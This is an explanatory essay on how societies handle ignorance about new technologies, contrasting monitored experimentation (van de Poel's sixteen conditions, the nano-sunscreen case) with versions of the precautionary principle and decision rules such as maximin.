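# Experimentation and precaution as responses to ignorance about new technologies

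## Acting when the harms of a technology cannot be foreseen

When nobody can say what harm a new technology will do, a society can respond with experimentation or precaution. Experimentation means introducing the technology gradually to learn its effects, while monitoring it and keeping the ability to change course or stop. Precaution means restricting the technology until knowledge improves, because serious harm is plausible, though unproven. Governments have faced this choice over drugs, pesticides, industrial chemicals, genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

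*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) traces the approach of taking small, monitored steps to the political scientist Charles Lindblom and the philosophers Karl Popper and John Dewey, who all wanted public decisions to be made by trial and correction. According to the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research organisation, precaution became a legal principle in West Germany's environmental laws in the 1970s. Treaties and statutes now contain weaker and stronger versions of it.

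### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People can be ignorant of a technology's effects in several ways, and a method that works for one kind of ignorance may be useless for another. The oldest distinction in use comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. A fire insurer cannot predict which house will burn, but with records of many thousands of houses it can estimate how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so unlike any others that no such group exists. He also briefly mentioned events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it makes little sense to call them errors of judgement.

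Later writers gave those events a category of their own. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, sorts incomplete knowledge by asking how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the probabilities. Under risk, as Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, sets it out, they know both well enough to calculate. Under uncertainty they can list the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance some of the outcomes are missing from the list. (Stirling has a fourth category, ambiguity, for cases in which people disagree about what counts as a benefit or a harm, sometimes long after the event.)

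A road bridge of a familiar design is a case of risk. Engineers have built many like it, know how they fail, and can calculate how much extra strength will make failure acceptably rare. Stirling (*Nature*, 2010) listed airline safety statistics and the epidemiology of familiar diseases among the other areas where such calculations can serve policy well.

Suppose that a trial of a new drug in two thousand patients turns up one case of liver damage, and that doctors have good reason to blame the drug. They face uncertainty, because they know what may happen to the next patient but not whether it will happen to one patient in five hundred or one in fifty thousand. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, describes a historical example. From 1969 onward, regulators knew that antibiotics in animal feed might breed resistance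 that would harm human patients, but they could not say how likely this was.

The standard example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They were inert under ordinary conditions and less hazardous in the usual ways than the substances they replaced. In 1974, scientists first proposed a mechanism by which such chemicals could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* says that before then, people had failed to appreciate even the possibility of an ozone hole, let alone its likelihood. A more careful risk assessment in 1950 would have made no difference, because the assessors would not have known to consider ozone.

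Stirling warns against assigning a whole technology to just one of these categories. A technology usually falls into several at once, and the categories that apply can change as people learn more. The European Environment Agency classes the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, as a matter of ignorance until 1959 and a calculable risk by 1965. The agency also distinguishes "institutional ignorance", where somebody has the relevant facts but the decision-makers do not, from "societal ignorance", where nobody has them. Better communication can cure institutional ignorance, but societal ignorance calls for research and enough variety in a society's technologies that one bad surprise does not affect everything.

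Officials may treat uncertainty or ignorance as if it were risk, because a number is easier to defend. Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives an example from nuclear power. For years, regulators used models that estimated the chance of a large radioactive release from a given reactor at less than one in a million per year. After the meltdown at Chernobyl in 1986 and three more at Fukushima in 2011, the observed rate was worse than one per 4,000 years of reactor operation. For the world's roughly 400 reactors, the models implied one such release every 2,500 years or more, while the observed rate implies one about every ten years. The observed rate is crude because it rests on very few accidents. But even if the three Fukushima meltdowns are counted as a single event, the models underestimated the rate by a factor of more than a hundred.

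### The control dilemma

Ignorance of a technology's effects is a problem partly because a society often cannot wait for them to appear and then put things right. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". This is called the control dilemma, or the Collingridge dilemma.

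The effects of a new technology are hard to know early on, even with effort. A young technology is still changing its form, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes, and its effects become visible only once firms have turned it into products, spread them widely and fitted them into social and economic life. While the CFC industry was small, for example, nobody suspected that the chemicals were harmful. By the time people did, CFCs had become what the European Environment Agency calls a technological monopoly, and too much depended on them for anyone to stop using them overnight, a state economists call lock-in.

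The two ways to try to escape this dilemma are to learn the technology's effects earlier and to keep the technology changeable for longer.

Most of the effort of recent decades has gone into learning about harms earlier. Van de Poel mentions several schools of technology assessment and the ethics programmes that accompanied the Human Genome Project. He doubts that foresight is enough, because surprises remain however hard people look. Trying to foresee harms can also distract people, because the scenarios that catch the imagination are often improbable. In nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed all the matter on the planet. Drexler later agreed that this "grey goo" was unlikely, but it had meanwhile drawn attention away from more pressing questions about nanotechnology.

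Still, foresight can achieve more than this example suggests. In the 1960s a British expert committee under Michael Swann foresaw many of the later difficulties with antibiotics in farming, but the response to its warnings failed. People can also know something useful about a surprise without knowing what it will be. As the European Environment Agency points out, chemists knew from the start that CFCs were new to nature and would persist and spread everywhere. From this they could have deduced that any problem that developed would take many years to go away.

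Collingridge preferred to keep technologies changeable. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure all raise that cost. He found these features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A system of many small units leaves more options open than a few very large ones, but it loses economies of scale, even in years when no unforeseen harm occurs.

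### When a technology is experimental

Newness alone is a poor guide to how little is known about a technology. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have so little operational experience with it that they cannot straightforwardly assess its social benefits and risks from experience. Laboratory tests and simulations help, but on his definition they cannot replace this experience, because much of what is unknown emerges only in use. Google Glass, a small computer worn like a pair of spectacles, was therefore experimental, while a new bridge of a known design is not.

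Van de Poel's nuclear example shows that whether a technology is still experimental can depend on which of its effects is being judged. When he wrote, people had more than fifty years of experience with nuclear energy, and in some respects it was no longer experimental. But waste from the same reactors needs safe storage for up to 10,000 years. Fifty years is half of one percent of that period, far too little experience to judge waste storage. Van de Poel concedes that he cannot draw a sharp line, and that the amount of experience needed will vary with the technology and the impact in question. That seems right, and it implies that a long and good safety record is evidence only about harms that would have shown up by now.

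### False alarms and missed hazards

A regulator can err by restricting something safe, which is a false alarm (statisticians say "false positive"), or by permitting something harmful, which is a missed hazard ("false negative"). Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, also count over-regulation of a real but minor risk as a false alarm.

Unless knowledge improves, a regulator that restricts more of the harmful technologies will tend to restrict more of the safe ones too. Suppose it must decide whether to restrict each of 100 new chemicals, ten of which are harmful, without knowing which ones. The only evidence is an animal test in which harmful chemicals score higher on average, but the scores overlap considerably. If the regulator restricts every chemical that gives at least a faint signal, it stops nine harmful chemicals and thirty safe ones. If it restricts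 only those that give a strong signal, it stops five of each.

| Rule | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict on a faint signal | 1 | 30 |
| Restrict on a strong signal | 5 | 5 |

The stricter demand for proof spares twenty-five safe chemicals but lets through four more harmful ones. If a missed hazard does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm (25 divided by 4), acting on the faint signal is the better rule. Only a better test can remove the overlap between the scores, and it can reduce both kinds of mistake together.

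Legal standards of proof range from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials. The European Environment Agency calls the choice among them a key political decision because it can radically change how severe the consequences of being wrong are and who bears them.

Ignorance makes regulation harder because there may be no test for the harm that turns out to matter. CFCs would have passed every toxicity test of their day. A regulator could have identified them for restriction only by using a cruder criterion, such as persistence in the environment, which would also have led to restrictions on persistent substances that never hurt anyone.

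Mistakes are also hard to count afterwards, especially false alarms. A missed hazard can be recognised from the people who fall ill, but a false alarm leaves little evidence because nobody used the technology long enough to establish a safety record. One review of 88 alleged false alarms, by Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues, accepted only four as genuine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that the review had used questionable criteria and had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The dispute is partly about how to treat unresolved cases, which may be the majority when a technology has been restricted.

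### Irreversible harm

Irreversible harm is harm that people cannot undo by stopping the activity that caused it. It differs from lock-in, where stopping would help but costs too much. When harm is irreversible, the damage remains or keeps growing even if a society can stop the activity immediately and cheaply.

In 2001, the European Environment Agency expected some thousands of extra skin cancers over the next fifty years from damage already done to the ozone layer, and many thousands of European deaths from mesothelioma among people who had already breathed in asbestos dust. In both cases, illness came so long after the first exposures that decades of harm were on their way before anyone could have acted on the evidence. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. A collapsed fish stock may recover slowly, or never.

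Experimentation relies on being able to stop an activity if it proves harmful. A small trial can teach a great deal while doing little damage if the harm appears quickly and ends when the activity ends. But if the harm takes thirty years to appear, the trial will look like a success for decades. Restriction can also cause irreversible losses, as when a patient dies while regulators hold back a drug that would have worked.

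### Permission and restriction are both decisions

Neither permitting a new technology nor restricting it is neutral, because people bear the consequences of either choice. Those who favour the technology may overlook this because they see permission as leaving people alone, and those who fear it may overlook it because they see restriction as leaving things as they are.

Permitting a new technology exposes people to effects that nobody knows about. Van de Poel argues that introducing one is a de facto experiment on society, because unforeseen consequences remain likely even after every reasonable effort to anticipate them. He quotes a European expert group that in 2007 described citizens as enrolled, without negotiation, "in experiments which are not called by name". Leaving aside the ethical conditions that a responsible experiment would have to meet, a de facto experiment lacks any arrangement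 for learning from it. Britain's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, shows the result. Veterinarians identified the disease in 1986. The government's early position relied in part on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. The European Environment Agency writes that in the meantime officials kept citing an absence of evidence in their reassurances, although nobody was looking for any.

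Restricting a technology also harms people, though they are harder to identify. The Rathenau Instituut, which generally favours precaution, warns that applying it hastily could mean forgoing benefits such as coatings that keep hospital surfaces free of germs and crops that withstand drought. Restriction also leaves the older technology in use, along with any harm it causes. Stirling therefore holds that precaution, properly applied, must cover every option, including doing nothing. If a cautious regulator had kept CFCs off the market from the beginning, the ozone layer would have been spared, but households would have kept living with the more hazardous chemicals that CFCs replaced, and only this second effect would have been visible at the time.

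## Introducing a technology as a monitored experiment

A society that permits a technology with unknown effects will learn about some of them from the people who use it or live near it. The Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that the society should therefore organise the introduction so that it learns quickly while doing little harm, an idea that began as a view about politics.

### From social reform to technology

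In the 1920s and 1930s, John Dewey described public policies as a kind of experiment, and moral principles as hypotheses that people should test in new situations. At about the same time, sociologists in Chicago used the word "experiment" for changes that nobody had planned. One of them, Albion Small, said in 1921 that laboratory scientists can arrange their own experiments, while social scientists mostly "have our experiments arranged for us".

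Karl Popper gave the idea its best-known form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers try a change in a limited part of society and learn from their errors. He opposed rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint, because when everything changes at once nobody can tell which change caused which result. He counted even opening a new shop as an experiment.

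The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion from the limits of what officials can analyze rather than from the logic of science. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that no official can list and compare every option, so most can do no better than change existing policy in small steps and make corrections as they go. Collingridge later applied this idea to technology as a way out of his control dilemma.

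In 1983 Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger brought the idea into engineers' training with a textbook, *Ethics in Engineering*. It treated engineering itself as social experimentation on the public and concluded that engineers need the public's informed consent.

In *Society as a laboratory*, the sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) explained why moving experiments out of the laboratory creates a moral problem. Society tolerates scientists' mistakes because laboratory work has practically no effect outside the laboratory, and this tolerance is one reason science advances so fast. But some questions about a reactor or a weedkiller can be answered only by running the reactor or spraying the weedkiller. Society then suffers the consequences of mistakes that would have stayed inside a laboratory, while the firms and agencies involved describe their work as applying proven knowledge.

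### The argument step by step

Van de Poel's version of the argument, published online in 2015, has four steps:

1. Some effects of a new technology appear only in use.
2. People who try to foresee its effects will therefore miss some of them.
3. Introducing it is therefore an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one.
4. It should therefore be a responsible experiment.

There is good evidence that some effects appear only in use, partly because trials can be too small to detect rare harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people has about an 82 percent chance of including no cases, whereas a million users would include about a hundred. Other effects depend on surroundings that no laboratory contains. Krohn and Weyer give the example of the insecticide DDT. Researchers found only gradually that it built up in the body fat of women and female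 animals, passed to their newborn, and collected in soil and groundwater. In 1948, when its use was just beginning, the American Medical Association warned that its chronic effects were "entirely unexplored".

Laboratory tests, however, could have revealed some surprises if anyone had thought to run them. *Sunscreens with Titanium Dioxide (TiO2) Nano-Particles* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2010) mentions a steel company that traced defects in its painted roofs to titanium dioxide in the sunscreen worn by the workers who installed them. A chemist could easily have tested sunscreen on roof paint, but had no reason to. More imaginative testing would catch some effects of this sort, but would be much less useful for catching effects like those of DDT.

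It is also hard to dispute that foresight leaves surprises. A major American study of reactor safety in 1974 did not cover the possibility that a fire in cable insulation might start a serious accident. The following year, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant started such a fire with a candle while looking for leaks. When engineers ran simulations that included candles as a possible cause of fire, they found unexpected weaknesses in the electrical safety systems of almost all American reactors. Foresight was still useful here, but the engineers learned what to examine only after an accident. The step also covers only technologies that are experimental in van de Poel's sense.

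Van de Poel uses this point against both of the usual ways of judging a new technology. Evidence-based appraisal relies on what people can prove, and precautionary appraisal on scenarios that might occur with unknown probability. Both concentrate on effects that somebody has already thought of, so a regulator using either can miss surprises. This criticism is fair to a regulator who restricts nanotechnology for fear of grey goo, but less fair to one who restricts persistent chemicals, because that rule would have restricted CFCs before anyone suspected they were harmful. Still, either regulator will miss surprises if they decide once and then stop looking.

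Whether every such introduction is an experiment depends on what the word means. For Krohn and Weyer, an experiment needs hypotheses, arrangements for observing the effects, and an organised research process. Where there is no research process, they prefer to speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes". They also report the sociologist Brian Wynne's objection that when a technology fails, the assumptions supposedly under test were often never stated or even recognised, so nobody can learn from the result. By these standards, much of what van de Poel calls a de facto experiment is not an experiment. People face unknown hazards whichever word is used, so the moral problem remains. But calling the introduction an experiment suggests that it will produce knowledge, and without monitoring it may not.

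The last step also needs a moral premise, because calling something an experiment does not settle how anyone ought to conduct it. Van de Poel's premise is that people who expose others to unknown hazards owe them something like what medical researchers owe their subjects. One of Krohn and Weyer's cases shows why good science is not enough. Between 1963 and 1965, the US Atomic Energy Commission funded tests in Idaho to follow radioactive iodine through air, grass, cows and milk. People took in the iodine by breathing the air on the test pasture or by drinking milk from cows that had grazed there. The scientists monitored the results carefully and changed the design from one test to the next. They learned far more than anyone learned from the early use of DDT, but Krohn and Weyer present the tests as an example of how real-life experiments can be "virtually criminal".

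Someone who accepts all this about radiation might still think a company should be free to sell ordinary products as long as they harm nobody. Van de Poel replies that nobody can promise an experimental technology will be harmless, and that the possibility of unknown harm is acceptable only if people can reasonably expect some benefit in return. This justifies asking for a benefit, but it gives less support to his other demands, which rest on the comparison with medicine.

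The argument also leaves open whether a particular technology should go ahead. Some experiments cannot be made responsible, and restricting them may be the reasonable course. *Reversible experiments*, a study of burying high-level nuclear waste deep underground, asked whether a society could both stop developing the method and undo its undesirable consequences. It concluded that burial could not be considered reversible.

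### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

To work out what makes an experiment responsible, van de Poel studied three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments; the Declaration of Helsinki, which guides doctors; and the Common Rule, which protects research subjects in the United States. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. He then adapted the requirements to technologies, whose risks may be unknown and may fall on people whom nobody can identify in advance.

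| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Limiting harm | Exhaust other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor, with care for privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Benefit and responsibility | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who sets up, monitors, adapts and stops the experiment |
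| Consent and influence | Inform the subjects; obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Fairness | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure that they particularly benefit; distribute hazards and benefits fairly; keep harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it |

Van de Poel asks the people running an experiment to keep harm small and respond when they see it. He cannot require them to do no harm, because the harm may be of a kind nobody has thought of. Suppose that a product injures one user in 1,000 within a year. A firm that sells it to 10,000 people and waits a year will have about ten injuries to learn from. If the firm had started with ten million customers, there would be about 10,000 injuries. Starting small helps only if somebody counts the injuries and the firm acts on them. A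 start this small would also probably miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000, so monitoring has to continue as sales grow.

Containment works best against hazards that people expect. Van de Poel adds resilience as a way to deal with unexpected ones. He takes the idea from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. For example, a city with several sources of electricity can cope better with an unforeseen fault in one of them.

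Medical codes require that the benefits of a study outweigh its risks. Van de Poel drops this requirement, because nobody can weigh unknown risks, and asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. His condition fits the limits of what people know, but most products on sale could probably meet it. Jacobs and colleagues prefer to compare only the risks and benefits that people can quantify at the time, and to repeat the comparison as evidence arrives. Their test is stricter about evidence, but at the start it gives no weight to unknown harms, which are the reason for calling the technology experimental.

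The history of dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product of making certain weedkillers, shows the need for clear responsibilities. After workers at the German firm Boehringer developed a severe skin disease, a scientist identified the poison and the firm's engineers changed the process to produce much less of it. Krohn and Weyer write that Boehringer warned manufacturers worldwide in 1957 and told them about the new method. Dow, an American manufacturer, filed the letter and forgot it, and production by the old method grew. Boehringer had monitored the effects, learned from them and shared what it learned, but nobody was responsible for making sure other firms acted on it.

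Martin and Schinzinger wanted informed consent from the public, but van de Poel thinks this asks too much. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect. If all of them had to agree, any one person could veto it, however large the benefit to everyone else. This matters less for a sunscreen, which each person can choose whether to wear, than for a nuclear power station, whose neighbours all share the risk of a meltdown. People also cannot give fully informed consent to an experimental technology, because some of the information they would need does not exist.

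Martin and Schinzinger saw part of the problem and proposed that, where individuals could not be identified, a group representing people with similar interests and exposure should consent on their behalf. They did not make clear whether the group had to be unanimous. If it did, one member could still veto the experiment, and if a majority is enough, van de Poel doubts that this is still informed consent. He therefore asks for collective approval from democratically legitimate bodies, such as an elected parliament.

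A majority might approve an experiment whose burdens fall on a minority. The rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it, together with the fairness conditions, are meant to prevent this. But the right to withdraw is weakest where people need it most. People who distrust a sunscreen can buy another, but they may have to move house to get away from a nearby reactor. A country's parliament also cannot consent for people abroad, who may be affected too, as they were when CFCs thinned the ozone layer.

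**Fairness.** The Nuremberg Code contains nothing specific about justice, which became a fuller part of human research ethics later. Technology policy seems to have a similar gap. *Responsible management of social experiments* compared existing policies with six values for responsible experimentation and found the policies lacking in justice. Fairness is also harder to judge when introducing a technology than in a medical trial, because a technology can shift power between groups as well as affect people's health.

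Van de Poel calls all sixteen conditions prima facie obligations, meaning that people must meet them unless they have a stronger moral reason not to. A fast-spreading epidemic might justify scaling up a vaccine sooner than the conditions normally allow. He also expects people to revise the list if applying it often leads to bad results. He does not want it used as a checklist, because that would suggest that a formula can settle questions that need public debate.

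*New Technologies as Social Experiments* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), a sympathetic commentary, points out that this flexibility leaves unclear whether some conditions are essential and whether others may be dropped for the sake of progress. A company with a profitable product will find reasons to override inconvenient conditions. The framework would therefore work better if someone other than the company decided which reasons were good enough, and the requirement of democratic approval is at least a step in that direction.

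### Sunscreen with nanoparticles

Titanium dioxide in sunscreen blocks ultraviolet light, but ordinary particles of it leave a white film on the skin. Manufacturers found that much smaller particles, called nanoparticles, make the lotion transparent. By 2010, sunscreens with these nanoparticles had been on the market for more than a decade. Jacobs and colleagues judged them by a slightly modified version of four conditions that van de Poel had proposed, and found that they failed all four.

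Manufacturers had not exhausted the other ways of learning about the particles. Jacobs and colleagues examined more than 150 laboratory studies and found that most concerned skin penetration, inhalation, cell damage and reactions to light. Few dealt with swallowing the particles or with their effects on wildlife. Many tested an industrial catalyst that was uncoated and had a different crystal structure from almost all the particles in sunscreens, so their results might not apply to sunscreens. Laboratories could have filled many of these gaps before the sunscreens went on sale.

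The experiment was also hard to control. Neither Europe nor the United States had a system for reporting adverse effects, and the available instruments could not easily distinguish manufactured nanoparticles from natural ones. The particles washed off when people swam or bathed, and sewage works were poorly suited to removing them.

Users could not properly consent because the law did not require manufacturers to say on the label that a sunscreen contained nanoparticles. Few did, since they expected customers to react badly. Someone who wanted to avoid the particles could stop using one brand but could not tell which others were free of them. Finally, nobody had to review the balance of risks and benefits as evidence came in. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that this was a large experiment in which "no data is being gathered and no learning takes place".

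The sunscreens would do a little better on van de Poel's later, longer list. People could reasonably expect a benefit, since the particles protect against ultraviolet light and can replace chemical filters that give some people allergic reactions. There was not much lock-in, because manufacturers could have gone back to other filters. But nobody was clearly responsible for learning from the experiment, and users had no say in how it was run. Vulnerable people had no special protection, even though some studies suggested that sunburned or damaged skin might let particles through.

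Some of these failures were easy to correct. Since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics makers to put the word "nano" after nanoparticle ingredients on the label, so users can identify and avoid them. Evidence on safety has also grown, and some of it is reassuring. The European Commission's *Sunscreens with titanium dioxide as nanoparticles* (2020) lists the particles as an approved filter. *Long-term exposure to commercially available sunscreens containing nanoparticles of TiO2 and ZnO* found no biological impact in hairless mice. However, *NanoTiO2 Sunscreen Does Not Prevent Systemic Oxidative Stress Caused by UV Radiation* (Pelclova, Navratil and colleagues, 2019) found that people absorb a small amount.

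Even if the particles prove harmless, the criticism of how manufacturers introduced them will still be valid, because the manufacturers did not know the particles were harmless and had made no arrangement to find out. Tests on mice or a small number of volunteers could have been done before millions of people were using the product.

### Permissionless innovation and the innovation principle

Van de Poel wants technologies to enter society so that people can learn from them, but he does not oppose regulation. The American policy scholar Adam Thierer also praises trial and error in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), though he draws a different conclusion from it. He argues that people should be free to try out new technologies and business models unless those who want to stop them make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise,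 through lawsuits, competition, consumer protection and changes in social habits.

The launch of the iPhone in 2007 shows how the two views differ. On Thierer's view, Apple needed nobody's approval and owed nobody a plan for studying how smartphones would affect their users. On van de Poel's view, a democratically legitimate body should have approved the introduction, and someone should have monitored those effects from the start and been able to change course. Thierer can fairly object that these requirements would be slow and expensive if they applied to every new gadget. Philosophical Disquisitions likewise doubts that anyone will follow them for the latest social networking app.

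Thierer's remedies work well when harm appears soon and its cause is easy to trace, as when a phone battery catches fire. They work less well when harm appears slowly, as with asbestos, because the company responsible may no longer exist when people fall ill. Companies do not lose customers to competitors over a harm that customers do not notice, and competition gave nano-sunscreen manufacturers a reason to keep quiet about the particles.

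The European "innovation principle" is addressed to lawmakers. In 2013 the chief executives of a group of large companies wrote to European Union leaders, asking that lawmakers take full account of the effect on innovation whenever they consider precautionary legislation. The European Commission later adopted a version of the principle to guide policymaking. Supporters see it as a counterweight to precaution, while critics fear that industry will use it to weaken protections for health and the environment.

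The principle neither permits nor forbids any technology. After considering how much innovation a strict law would prevent, a lawmaker could follow the principle and still pass the law, or could decide that the loss was too great and leave nano-sunscreen alone. The second choice would satisfy the principle even if nobody labelled the bottles or recorded any ill effects, but van de Poel would still call the sale of those sunscreens an experiment and ask who was running it.

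## Restricting a technology until more is known

A society that doubts it can experiment responsibly with a technology can restrict the technology until people understand it better. The reasoning behind this is usually called the precautionary principle, although that term has more than twenty definitions.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same structure in the different versions of the precautionary principle. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) summarise it in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, each version has a harm condition (the feared effect), a knowledge condition (how much people must know about the link between the activity and that effect) and a remedy (what they should do when both conditions hold).

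Different ways of filling in these three parts produce very different rules. One version would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Another would replace the activity with an alternative, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that it will lead to irreversible harm. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives both examples in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He thinks regulators should adjust the parts to each case.

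The knowledge condition, which says how much evidence of harm justifies a restriction, is the hardest to set. Turner and Hartzell observe that every risky activity qualifies if the slightest indication of harm is enough. But if regulators need strong evidence, they cannot use the precautionary principle in the uncertain cases where people want it. A rule that required a plausible mechanism of harm would have delayed any restriction on CFCs until 1974.

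### Three versions of the principle

| Version | Cost | Burden of proof | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 (1992) | Measures must be cost-effective | Left open | Less than full certainty of harm is enough to act |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Left open | On those who propose the activity | Left open |
| Proof of harmlessness | No limit | On those who propose the activity | Evidence that the harm will not occur |

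Governments adopted Principle 15 at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, the principle bars them from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The commitment is weak because, as Turner and Hartzell point out, a government can comply while doing nothing if it gives another reason, such as expense. Stirling notes that more states, including sceptical ones such as the United States, have accepted this wording than any other.

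The Wingspread Statement came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens any harm to health or the environment, even if some causes and effects are not fully established. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof, and the decision must be open and democratic and must consider alternatives. But the statement does not settle who pays for the precautions, and Turner and Hartzell add that even giving up an activity involves a loss. It also provides no guidance when protecting health conflicts with protecting the environment, as might happen if a genetically modified crop fed malnourished people but endangered wild plants.

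The strictest version forbids an activity until its proponents show it to be harmless. In 2002 the American environmentalist Brent Blackwelder wanted regulators to prevent potentially damaging activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". If regulators applied this standard literally, hardly any new product could pass, since even a large trial can miss a rare harm.

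The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. People often confuse the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a common misconception that a firm bearing the burden must prove absolute safety. The firm may only have to meet a lower standard.

Suppose the evidence leaves a regulator 70 percent confident that a new pesticide is harmless. Farmers may use it whether critics must show that it is probably harmful or the maker must show that it is probably harmless, because the critics would fail and the maker would succeed. The regulator would restrict it only if the maker had to meet a higher standard, such as 95 percent confidence. Shifting the burden of proof to the maker without raising the standard matters most when there is hardly any evidence either way,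 which is common with new technologies.

### Giving more weight to the bad forecast

The German philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early argument for precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in English in 1984. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a responsibility toward the future.
2. They cannot know how likely or how severe the long-range harms of their actions will be.
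3. If they had to know this before acting, their responsibility would have no practical effect.
4. They therefore need a rule for acting on uncertain forecasts, and it should be to give the "prophecy of doom" more weight than the "prophecy of bliss".

The first three steps show only that people need some rule. A rule that favoured the optimists would guide action just as well. To reach his conclusion, Jonas also needs the premise that wrongly believing a pessimist does less harm than wrongly believing an optimist. This is plausible when the harm would be permanent and the benefit can wait, but much less so for a drug that patients will die without. Turner and Hartzell also complain that Jonas never said how much more weight the bad forecast should get.

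Another objection is that people who systematically discount good news will end up with false beliefs, which may do more harm than good over time. But a regulator can apply Jonas's rule to its decisions without distorting its beliefs. If the evidence suggests a 10 percent chance that a chemical is harmful, the regulator need not pretend that the chance is 50 percent to justify restricting it. The restriction is reasonable if permitting a harmful chemical would be more than nine times as bad as restricting a safe one.

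Sometimes regulators can say only that the probability of harm from a technology is somewhere between zero and one. In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword argue that restriction is then rational if the harm would be worse than an unnecessary loss of the technology's benefits. This test at least makes regulators consider the benefits they would give up.

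But the rule could justify restricting a technology to prevent a very improbable harm. If the harm would be twice as bad as the lost benefit, a regulator following the rule would restrict the technology, whereas one who could estimate the probability of harm would do so only if that probability exceeded one in three. So it matters a lot whether the probability really is unknown. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people typically have at least a vague sense of how likely the outcomes are.

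### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based his version of the precautionary principle on a decision rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule requires no probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option will yield either 7 or 6, and another will yield either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, even if there is a 99 percent chance that the second will yield 15.

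In 2006 Gardiner therefore limited the rule with conditions that he drew from the political philosopher John Rawls. People should follow it when:

- they cannot estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they fear are realistic.

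He argued that the rule, limited in this way, gives the right answer in cases where most people already accept precaution, such as buying insurance. That is some reason to trust it in similar cases.

CFCs in spray cans came close to meeting the conditions in 1974. Nobody could say how likely serious ozone loss was, but scientists had proposed a realistic mechanism for it, and the outcome would have been unacceptable. Giving up the cans meant using something like a pump spray, which most people could tolerate. Refrigeration was a harder case, because the older refrigerants were hazardous and people cared a good deal about the improvement CFCs offered. In 1950 the rule would not have helped with either product, because it compares only outcomes that people have thought of. It is therefore a rule for uncertainty and cannot deal with ignorance by itself.

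Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When they hold, several decision rules that conflict in other cases all lead to precaution, so such cases do not show which rule to follow when the rules conflict.

An example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how rules can conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it. The lake's death would count as a loss of 12, and the chemical's effects on animals that drink the water as a loss of 5. Scientists disagree about what will happen:

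| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because a loss of 12 is better than a loss of 17. Minimax regret compares each result with the best achievable in the same circumstances. Adding the chemical can fall short of that best by at most 5, and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule recommends adding it. Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer, while other writers defend minimax regret because it takes some account of benefits forgone. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, denies that any single decision rule can capture precaution.

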